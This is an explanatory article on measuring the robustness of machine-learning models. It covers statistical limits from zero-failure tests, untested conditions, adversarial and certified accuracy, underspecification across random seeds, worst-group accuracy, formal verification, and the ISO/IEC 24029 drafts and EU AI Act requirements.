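| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Even a low upper limit on an error rate may not settle a decision. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a rare condition that gave no false positives in 13,000 cases. Its false positive rate could be anything from zero to 3/13,000, so its positive predictive value could be anything from 100% down to 1.7%.

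The required number of tests becomes impractical for the most dangerous systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per 10^9 hours. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer started with no idea of its failure rate λ, treating all values as equally likely. After the test, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over this density gives

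P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another t₀ hours without one. To be 50% confident that it will run for 10^9 hours without a failure, an observer must first see it run for 10^9 hours without one, which would take a single copy about 114,000 years.

The count also starts again when developers change the program, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Retraining a neural network raises the same problem, since it can make correct answers wrong.

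One objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that statisticians should include what they already know. Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior knowledge counts, but show that a strong claim requires a lot of it. An observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed that figure beforehand. A developer's good record can't justify that much confidence. If ten earlier products all met the requirement and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 92%.

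Simulation has made long tests cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether to trust the test software and the "oracle" that decides if each output is right. Three million automatically graded answers without a failure would mean little if the grader always missed the kind of mistake the model makes. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits others have attributed to them, because what testing can support depends on the system and the budget. Sampling works well for modest claims. If a system passes all of 300 randomly chosen tests, that is good evidence of a failure rate below 1%, provided that conditions stay the same.

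### Conditions that nobody tested

The limit of 0.3% from a thousand passes applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector passes a thousand random tests in daylight, but 5% of its real use is at night. The failure rate at night could be 100%, so the limit on the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.3%.

It would still be 5.0% after a million daytime tests. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software. An operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability at one site from tests at another.

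Nobody can test every possible input. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible 28 × 28 images made of only black and white pixels. Nearly all of them look like random noise, and no camera will produce them. The number of possible inputs also doesn't affect the rule of three, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. The number does matter for claims about every input, which testing a sample can't establish.

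A tester can deal with known gaps by sampling each condition separately. Three hundred passes at night would put an upper bound of 1% on the night-time failure rate. But ISO's draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of conditions. Ten conditions that are each present or absent, such as rain, darkness and a dirty lens, have 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take about 307,000 tests. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations matter, and they may leave out one in which the model fails.

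The developers could also have the detector recognise unfamiliar inputs and hand control to a person. If it handed over 80% of night scenes, the upper limit on the rate of failures without a handover would drop to 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.3%. But the developers would need a collection of night scenes to measure the 80%, and they could use the same scenes to test the detector directly.

### Inputs that are almost the same

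Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry, because a bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 40. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity. Its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of a measurable stress such as weight.

Neural networks can also fail on an input that barely differs from one they got right. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Small changes add up when they all push the score the same way, as in the earlier example of a model that had fitted wrong labels. Suppose a linear model of a 784-pixel image gives each pixel a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.02 typically changes the score by about 0.02 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.06. Changing each pixel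 by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by about 0.02 × 0.1 × 784 = 1.6. If an image's score is 1 above the threshold, the deliberate change would bring it below, but practically no random noise of this size would, so even thousands of tests with random noise would not reveal the weakness.

If nobody is trying to fool the model, such inputs may be too rare to matter. The upper limit on the failure rate estimated from a random sample already accounts for them, since it covers all failures that occur naturally. This reasoning works for a model that sorts holiday photographs but not for a spam filter, because spammers choose their messages after seeing what gets through. Testers of spam filters need to measure adversarial accuracy, the share of answers that stay right under the worst small changes an attack can find.

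### Models that pass for different reasons

If a thousand test photographs show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, a model can label them all correctly using either the animal's shape or the background. Some of the earlier bird classifiers used the background. The test results don't show which method a model uses, and a million more photographs of the same kind would not help.

A model can rely on a misleading feature even when shape is enough to give the right answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, tested a linear classifier that separates the first five digits from the other five, using data in which the digit's shape was always sufficient. They added a value that imitated a background colour. This value tended to match the class during training but always pointed to the wrong class in the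 test. As they strengthened the match in training, the classifier's test accuracy fell.

Which of several explanations a model learns in training can also depend on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Its simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. The rate is 0.3 per day if β = 1.3 per day and D = 1 day, and also if β = 0.4 per day and D = 10 days. Early data can't distinguish the two cases, but infections peak at about 3% of the population in the first and 40% in the second.

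D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, varying the last stage of its training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
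|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated images varies with the seed, from about 15% to 25% within two standard deviations of the average. A developer couldn't use the ordinary score to find the better copies, because its correlation with accuracy on each kind of damaged image was not clearly different from zero. But the seed made little difference to accuracy on images with changed brightness, and accuracy varied most on images so badly damaged that ResNet-50 was nearly useless. BiT's results on images with changed contrast are better evidence of a practical problem.

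The medical evidence is mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more in AUROC on a new type of camera than on the ordinary test, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample didn't explain this (p = 0.007). Two copies had almost the same calibration curves on four familiar cameras but very different ones on the new camera. Ten copies of a skin-disease model also differed in accuracy on patients with the same skin type, but this looked like more than chance for only one of the four skin types the researchers checked (p = 0.03). With four independent checks, at least one such result would occur about 11% of the time even if there were no real differences.

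The problem was clearer in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models' accuracy on ordinary test data ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. The researchers then tested them on HANS, where word overlap between the sentences no longer reveals the answer. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two tests was only 0.07.

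These results don't necessarily contradict those of Miller and colleagues, who found that accuracy on new data often rises with accuracy on the original test. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose ordinary test scores differed too little to predict much. Test accuracy can therefore help a buyer choose between models when their scores differ widely, but not when they are nearly equal.

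If a hospital uses only one trained copy of a model, testing that copy under the conditions the hospital expects is a good answer to underspecification. But D'Amour and colleagues conclude that stress tests describe individual trained models, not architectures or learning algorithms, so a retrained model needs new tests.

Later work shows that even a copy that does well on one robustness test may not do well on the next. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, which depends on a proof that small changes to an input can't alter the model's label. It compared results for different seeds on two test sets. For handwritten digits, the lowest correlation between the sets was 96.6%, so seeds that did well on one set also did well on the other. On Mars Frost, another image collection, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

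Variation between random seeds also raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another, as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) showed in simulations of medical-imaging studies. Ordinary test scores can vary between seeds too. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), a language model's accuracy on the reasoning task COPA had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points across five seeds (a variance of 12.8).

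### Explanations of single predictions

Some developers support a claim of robustness by explaining individual predictions. A heat map, for example, might show that a skin-cancer model based its answer on the lesion rather than the surrounding skin. ISO's draft calls this relevance analysis and warns that each explanation is valid only for its own input. Relevance can vary widely between inputs, and a person has to interpret each result, so generalising from a few cases amplifies that person's bias. A set of heat maps offered as evidence of robustness therefore needs the same checks on selection, number and coverage as a set of correct answers.

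Explanations are more useful for finding faults than for showing that a model is robust. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion model that relied strongly on surgical ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. A heat map that highlighted the marks would be a good reason to test whether removing them changes the diagnosis.

### Examples that test a specific claim

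If ink changes the model's diagnosis of even one photograph, the claim that ink never affects the model is false. It doesn't matter how long the tester searched for that photograph, because the claim covers every photograph. Searching for failures is therefore a fair test of the claim, although selecting successes to support it would be unfair. A single counterexample doesn't give a failure rate, so it can't refute the weaker claim that ink changes fewer than 1% of diagnoses.

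The two photographs, with and without ink, form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the condition under test. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the ink must have caused any change in its diagnosis. Comparing inked lesions with other, unmarked lesions would be less convincing, because doctors mark the lesions that already look suspicious.

A contrast set contains several slightly edited versions of one case, usually including some that change the right answer. The versions that change the answer matter because a model that always answers "benign" passes every test in which the answer should stay the same. D'Amour and colleagues used sets of sentences such as "a doctor is walking", "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to measure whether BERT associated each profession with women or men. They compared these associations with the real share of women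 in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the version of the model, although all versions did about equally well on the ordinary test of sentence similarity.

CheckList is a method for automatically generating many such tests of language models. In ISO's examples, a tester swaps neighbouring letters, or adds a random web address to a social media post, and checks that the output stays the same. For a model that rates how positive a text is, the tester can add a positive phrase and check that the model's confidence in a positive rating doesn't fall. These tests don't need labels, because they compare the model's outputs with each other. However, the tester must know how each edit affects the right answer, and even swapping two letters can change a word's meaning, as when "united" becomes "untied".

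Comparing a model's answers to the same texts before and after an edit can reveal changes that overall accuracy hides. Suppose typing errors in 1,000 texts turn 50 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, although the errors affected 80 answers. If the model's answer changed for none of 300 randomly chosen texts, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such changes at about 1%, but only for similar texts and typing errors.

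One example can show how a model labels the inputs near it if there is a proven limit on how fast the model's score can change. Suppose the score can't change by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If an example's score is m above the threshold, every input closer to it than m/L gets the same label. With a score of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and an L of 2, that holds for every input closer than 0.2.

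This reply works only if someone has proved the value of L. ISO describes a method that estimates it from samples, but recommends using such methods only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness. Even a proof guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the original label is wrong, the model is wrong throughout most or all of the neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods are also tiny compared with the space of inputs. If each example covered every change of up to 0.1 in the brightness of each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, covering all greyscale images of 784 pixels would still take 5^784, or about 10^548, examples.

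### What to ask for with a set of examples

Suppose a company says that its speech recogniser is robust to background noise, and offers 300 accurate transcripts of recordings made in noisy cafés. The strength of this evidence depends on how many recordings the company tried and how it chose them. If the 300 are all the results from a random sample, and the company decided beforehand what counts as accurate, they support a failure rate below 1% in similar cafés. If the company picked them from a larger set of transcripts, they show only that the recogniser can sometimes transcribe noisy speech.

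The buyer also needs to know which cafés, speakers and microphones the sample covers, and whether the company tested the version now on sale. For use in a factory, the buyer needs recordings with factory noise. If the recogniser does badly on them, testing it on the same speech with and without the noise would show whether the cause is the noise or the workers' accents or vocabulary.

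## Measures that test robustness directly

Running the speech recogniser on the same speech with and without factory noise tests its robustness directly, because only the noise changes. Researchers have several such measures, which differ in the changes they cover and in how strong a claim a good result supports.

### Performance falls by no more than a stated amount

The simplest measure is the performance drop:

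drop = performance on normal data − performance on altered data.

Suppose the recogniser gets 90% of 500 quiet recordings right and 86% of 500 noisy recordings of other speakers. The drop is 4 points, with a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.86 × 0.14/500) = 2.1 points, so the true drop could be anything from zero to eight points. Adding noise to the same 500 quiet recordings would usually give a narrower range, because a speaker who is hard to understand in quiet is hard to understand in noise too. Either way, the result applies only to noise like that in the test.

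A small drop can also make a weak model look better than it is. A coin toss, for instance, has a drop of zero on any balanced two-class data. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) reports a realistic case among models that predict where a car will go next. The researchers divided about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes into familiar ones, for training and validation, and an unusual 15% for testing. In one version of the benchmark, the test scenes were those with the most road users who had no influence on the car. The researchers removed these road users, which ideally should not change a prediction.

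| Model | Error on familiar scenes | Error on test scenes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive model | 12.0 | 13.4 | 11% |
| Wayformer | 2.9 | 3.5 | 20% |

The error is the distance in metres between the car's real end point and the best of six predicted ones, plus a small penalty for low confidence in that prediction. Wayformer's error rises by 0.6 metres, and the naive model's by 1.4. The naive model looks more robust when the increase is measured as a percentage, but its error is still almost four times Wayformer's.

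The naive model uses only the car's own past movements, so removing bystanders can't affect it. Its error must have risen because the test scenes were harder in other ways. Some of Wayformer's increase may have the same cause, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing bystanders.

Navarro and colleagues report two scores to deal with weak models. Both divide a reference error by the model's error, so higher is better:

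score = √(ratio on familiar scenes × ratio on test scenes), averaged over five metrics.

For quality, the reference is the naive model. For stability, it is the same kind of model trained and tested on a random split of the scenes. On the error in the table, Wayformer's quality is √(4.14 × 3.84) = 3.99 and its stability is √(0.96 × 0.80) = 0.88. These are the averages over all five metrics and three kinds of shift:

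| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model has the best stability and the worst quality, so the two scores together are much more useful than a drop alone, but they still omit relevant details. Wayformer has the highest quality, but in the version without bystanders its predicted paths came too close to another road user in 6.7% of familiar scenes, compared with 3.7% for the naive model. The naive model's stability is above 1 only because of the version that tests on unusual road layouts, where even the familiar scenes were easier for it than a random selection. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per version and attribute all the differences to the shift, although some could come from the random seed.

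An older measure, corruption error, also uses a reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, together with ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test images with 15 types of artificial damage at five levels of severity. For each type of damage,

corruption error = (model's total error over the five levels)/(AlexNet's total error over the five levels),

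and the mean over the 15 types is the headline figure. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, scores 100% by definition. The later ResNet-50 scored 77%, which looks like a large gain in robustness. But its error on undamaged images was also much lower, at 24% compared with 44%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's ordinary error first, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet models.

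ImageNet-C is now mainly of historical interest as a test of unexpected damage, because its 15 corruption types are public and developers can train on similar images. When they do, a low corruption error shows that the model handles familiar kinds of damage. This helps predict how well the model will work on blurred images, but less so how well it will work with a new camera.

### Every known group gets good results

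Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of a stated list of groups:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy_g.

Suppose a speech recogniser is right for 96% of 950 native speakers and 60% of 50 non-native speakers, for an average accuracy of 94.2%. A second version is right for 94% of the native speakers and 84% of the non-native speakers, for an average of 93.5%. A developer who looks only at averages will keep the first version, even though it fails 40% of the non-native speakers and the second fails 16%.

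| Version | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 60% | 94.2% | 60% |
| B | 94% | 84% | 93.5% | 84% |

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy in any mix of the groups, because accuracy in a mix is a weighted average of the group accuracies. Version B will be at least 84% accurate in a company where everyone is a non-native speaker, as long as its accuracy within each group stays the same. That assumption fails if the company's staff have accents that weren't in the test.

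In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) tested networks that labelled people in celebrity portraits as blond or not blond. An ordinary network was right on 94.8% of the test images but only 41.1% of those of blond men. Training that concentrated on the group with the highest loss, combined with strong regularisation to limit overfitting, raised accuracy on blond men to 86.7% and lowered the average to 93.5%. The improvement is far larger than the uncertainty from the small number of blond men in the test set.

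The lowest accuracy measured across many small groups is biased downwards. If a model is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups and the tester has 50 cases from each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 81%. A tester can avoid this bias by using one set of cases to find the worst group and another to measure its accuracy. Worst-group accuracy also misses groups that nobody has defined, such as those that OODSelect searches for.

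### No attack that anyone has tried succeeds

To measure adversarial accuracy, a tester has to state the largest allowed change, ε:

adversarial accuracy = share of cases with f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x.

On CIFAR-10, a common limit lets each colour value change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Testers can't try every allowed change, so they search for one that makes the model fail. Any failure they find is real, but a better search might find failures they missed, so the measured accuracy under these changes is only an upper bound on the true value.

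Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. If a quick search finds changes that cause errors on 20 of those 90 images, the model's adversarial accuracy is 70%. If a more thorough search finds them for 50, the same model's adversarial accuracy is 40%, and the true value could be lower still.

Weak searches made many early defences look much more robust than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven of them worked mainly by making it hard for the usual searches to find harmful changes. Searches adapted to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) then combined four different searches into a standard test called AutoAttack.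 Of the more than 50 published models tested, all but one had a lower adversarial accuracy than its developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack and accounts for stronger attacks as researchers find them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 8/255, by about three points to 74%. Their model was about 94% accurate on unaltered images. They estimate that people would reach only about 90% on such attacks, because some of the altered images no longer show the original object. The highest achievable score is therefore probably below 100%, but the best model was still well short of it.

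High adversarial accuracy also applies only to the kind of change tested. A model that withstands small changes to each colour value may still fail when someone rotates the image or sticks a label on the object. A developer who reports it should state the type and size of the changes, which methods the testers used to search for changes that cause errors, and whether they adapted those methods to the model.

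### No change within a stated distance can alter the label

Certified accuracy is the share of cases where a model is correct and there is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters its label. It is a lower bound on adversarial accuracy. If a proof exists for 25 of the 100 images in the example above, the true adversarial accuracy is between 25% and 40%.

Randomised smoothing gives such guarantees for large networks. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original model on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Moving the input by a distance r can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.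 The label therefore can't change while

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ,

and solving for r gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. This is the Euclidean distance between two images, with every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A change within this radius could alter a single value by up to 0.64, but if it altered all of them equally, each could change by at most 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 255-step scale.

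The probabilities p_A and p_B are estimates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, ran the model on 100,000 noisy copies of each image to calculate limits on them that hold with 99.9% confidence. If every copy gets the same label, the lower limit for p_A is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised the accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using an existing model to remove the noise before classification.

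The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original model. If a company certifies the smoothed version but deploys the original because 100,000 runs per image are too slow, it has no guarantee for the product it sells.

Formal verification analyses the network itself. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on formal methods, gives the example of a network that labels a photograph as a car. Verification checks whether changing the value of any one pixel could change that label. A verifier can prove that no such change exists, find a counterexample or return an inconclusive result.

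Inconclusive results often come from approximations that make the calculation faster. Suppose two units in a network both output the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit would calculate a range of −1 to 1, which may be too wide to prove anything about the label. Exact methods avoid this but can take too long. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If the input to 50 of these units could be either positive or negative, an exact verifier may have to check up to 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations.

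ISO/IEC consider formal methods applicable to all types of neural network but acknowledge problems of scale. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, is suitable for convolutional networks with millions of parameters, according to its developers, but large language models have billions. Faster software won't be enough to verify language models, because a verifier needs an exact definition of the inputs to cover, and nobody has mathematically defined all the rewordings that keep a question's meaning.

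### Failures are rarer than a stated rate

A verifier that finds one counterexample reports that the model is not robust, whether such failures are common or almost never happen. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate how common they are:

failure probability = P(margin(x′) ≤ 0),

where x′ is a randomly altered input and the margin is the right label's score minus the highest score of any other label.

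Ordinary sampling is too slow for very rare failures. If one altered input in a billion makes the model fail, the tester needs about 100 billion of them to see 100 failures. Multilevel splitting divides the problem into steps with lower and lower margins, L₁ > L₂ > ... > 0:

P(margin ≤ 0) = P(margin ≤ L₁) × P(margin ≤ L₂ | margin ≤ L₁) × ...

The tester draws random inputs and keeps those with the lowest margins, say the lowest 10%. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce new inputs whose margins are also below that cutoff, and again keeps the lowest 10%. Nine such steps reach inputs with a probability of 0.1^9, or one in a billion. Even with a million runs per step, this takes nine million runs, compared with 100 billion for plain random sampling.

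These measures can give very different results for the same model. In the earlier example of a linear model and a 784-pixel image, the weights are all 0.1 or −0.1, and the image's score is 1 above the threshold.

| Question about this image | Answer |
|---|---|
| What change to every pixel can certainly not alter the label? | Less than 1/78.4 = 0.013 |
| Can some change of 0.02 per pixel alter the label? | Yes |
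| How often does a random change of 0.02 per pixel, up or down, alter the label? | About once in 10^76 tries |

The second answer matters most for a spam filter, and the third for a camera with random sensor noise. But the third holds only if each pixel changes independently. Real disturbances such as fog and shadows change many pixels together, which could make the probability far higher.

Webb and colleagues matched the results of formal verification on benchmark problems and also applied their method to larger networks. Any failure the method finds is real, but if it finds none, the tester has only a statistical estimate that none exist, because the random moves could miss a small, isolated region of failures. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned the estimate into a hypothesis test that counts a network as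 locally robust if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level chosen beforehand. They proved guarantees for finite numbers of samples and applied the test to large networks with relatively few runs.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards on the robustness of neural networks sort methods into three kinds. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the European adoption of Part 1 of the series, lists them:

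- statistical methods, which measure performance on data
- formal methods, which prove properties of the network
- empirical methods, which include field trials, testing after the event and benchmarking

Performance drop and failure probability are statistical measures, while formal verification relies on mathematical proof. Randomised smoothing combines the two approaches by applying a mathematical proof to probabilities estimated by sampling. According to Part 2, which covers formal methods and appeared in 2023, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis.

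ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, which covers statistical methods, requires an organisation to state which changes the system should withstand, and to set its thresholds in advance and justify them. A threshold can be the largest acceptable drop in performance, the largest acceptable share of failed tests, or a critical failure probability. The organisation must also document how it selected, generated or altered the test data. These rules prevent a developer from testing many conditions and reporting only those in which the model did well.

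The draft also requires tests after the system goes into use. The organisation must regularly collect data that represent the system's current use and test it on them against the original thresholds. If the system continues to learn, the organisation must test each update on both the old and the new data. The draft recommends retesting when engineers move a network to different hardware, because a change in numerical precision can alter its outputs.

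The draft has several gaps:

- It gives no numerical thresholds. This is reasonable for a standard that covers both games and medical devices, but a lenient organisation could comply with a threshold of 30 points.
- A system counts as robust if its measured drop is below the threshold, and the draft does not require a confidence interval. The speech recogniser with a drop of 4 points would pass at a threshold of 5, although its true drop could be 8.
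- The drop criterion includes no minimum level of performance, so the coin toss would pass.
- The section on measuring adversarial robustness is one short paragraph. It names some standard searches but doesn't require testers to check that they are strong enough or to adapt them to the model.
- It suggests that low entropy, meaning high confidence across all predictions, indicates robustness. A model that is confidently wrong on new data also has low entropy. The supply-chain models that lost most of their coverage during the pandemic looked more certain as they failed.

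The ISO/IEC draft is dated December 2025 and went out for comment in early 2026. BSI published it in Britain on 2 February, and Finland accepted comments until 6 April. A company that adopts the draft should check its procedures against the final text.

### Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. It does not set a numerical level for any of them.

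Under the accuracy duty, the instructions for use must state the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. The robustness duty concerns how the system handles errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Providers can meet this duty partly with backup or fail-safe plans, and they must meet it separately, whatever accuracy they declare.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, together with known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. For a model like ADNEX, one such circumstance is a change in cancer prevalence, because the declared PPV would be too high for a clinic where cancer is much rarer. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include performance for specific groups of people.

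Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue, whereas ISO/IEC's draft counts resistance to them as part of in-domain robustness. A company that follows both needs to make sure that one of its teams runs the adversarial tests.

These duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay did not change the core requirements, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

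One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. A system that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness as separate areas in the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, which covers quality management and supports a presumption of compliance with Article 17 but not Article 15.

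Public sources give different titles for the draft standard EN 18229-2. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), calls it "Accuracy and robustness" and shows that its comment period closed on 6 January 2026. A Luxembourg government overview from July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), calls it "Transparency" and lists no part on accuracy and robustness among its major projects. The committee may have reorganised the series, but neither document explains the difference.

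To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some drafts could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry had a positive result. The committee would then address any comments in the next version. A robustness standard could come out sooner this way, but its first edition might contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

Until the Official Journal lists a standard that covers Article 15, providers preparing for 2027 have to choose and defend their own metrics, test conditions and thresholds. ISO/IEC's draft offers a reasonable structure for that work, but following it would not create a presumption of compliance. Providers that use the draft should add what it leaves out, including a minimum performance level and a confidence interval for every drop in performance.
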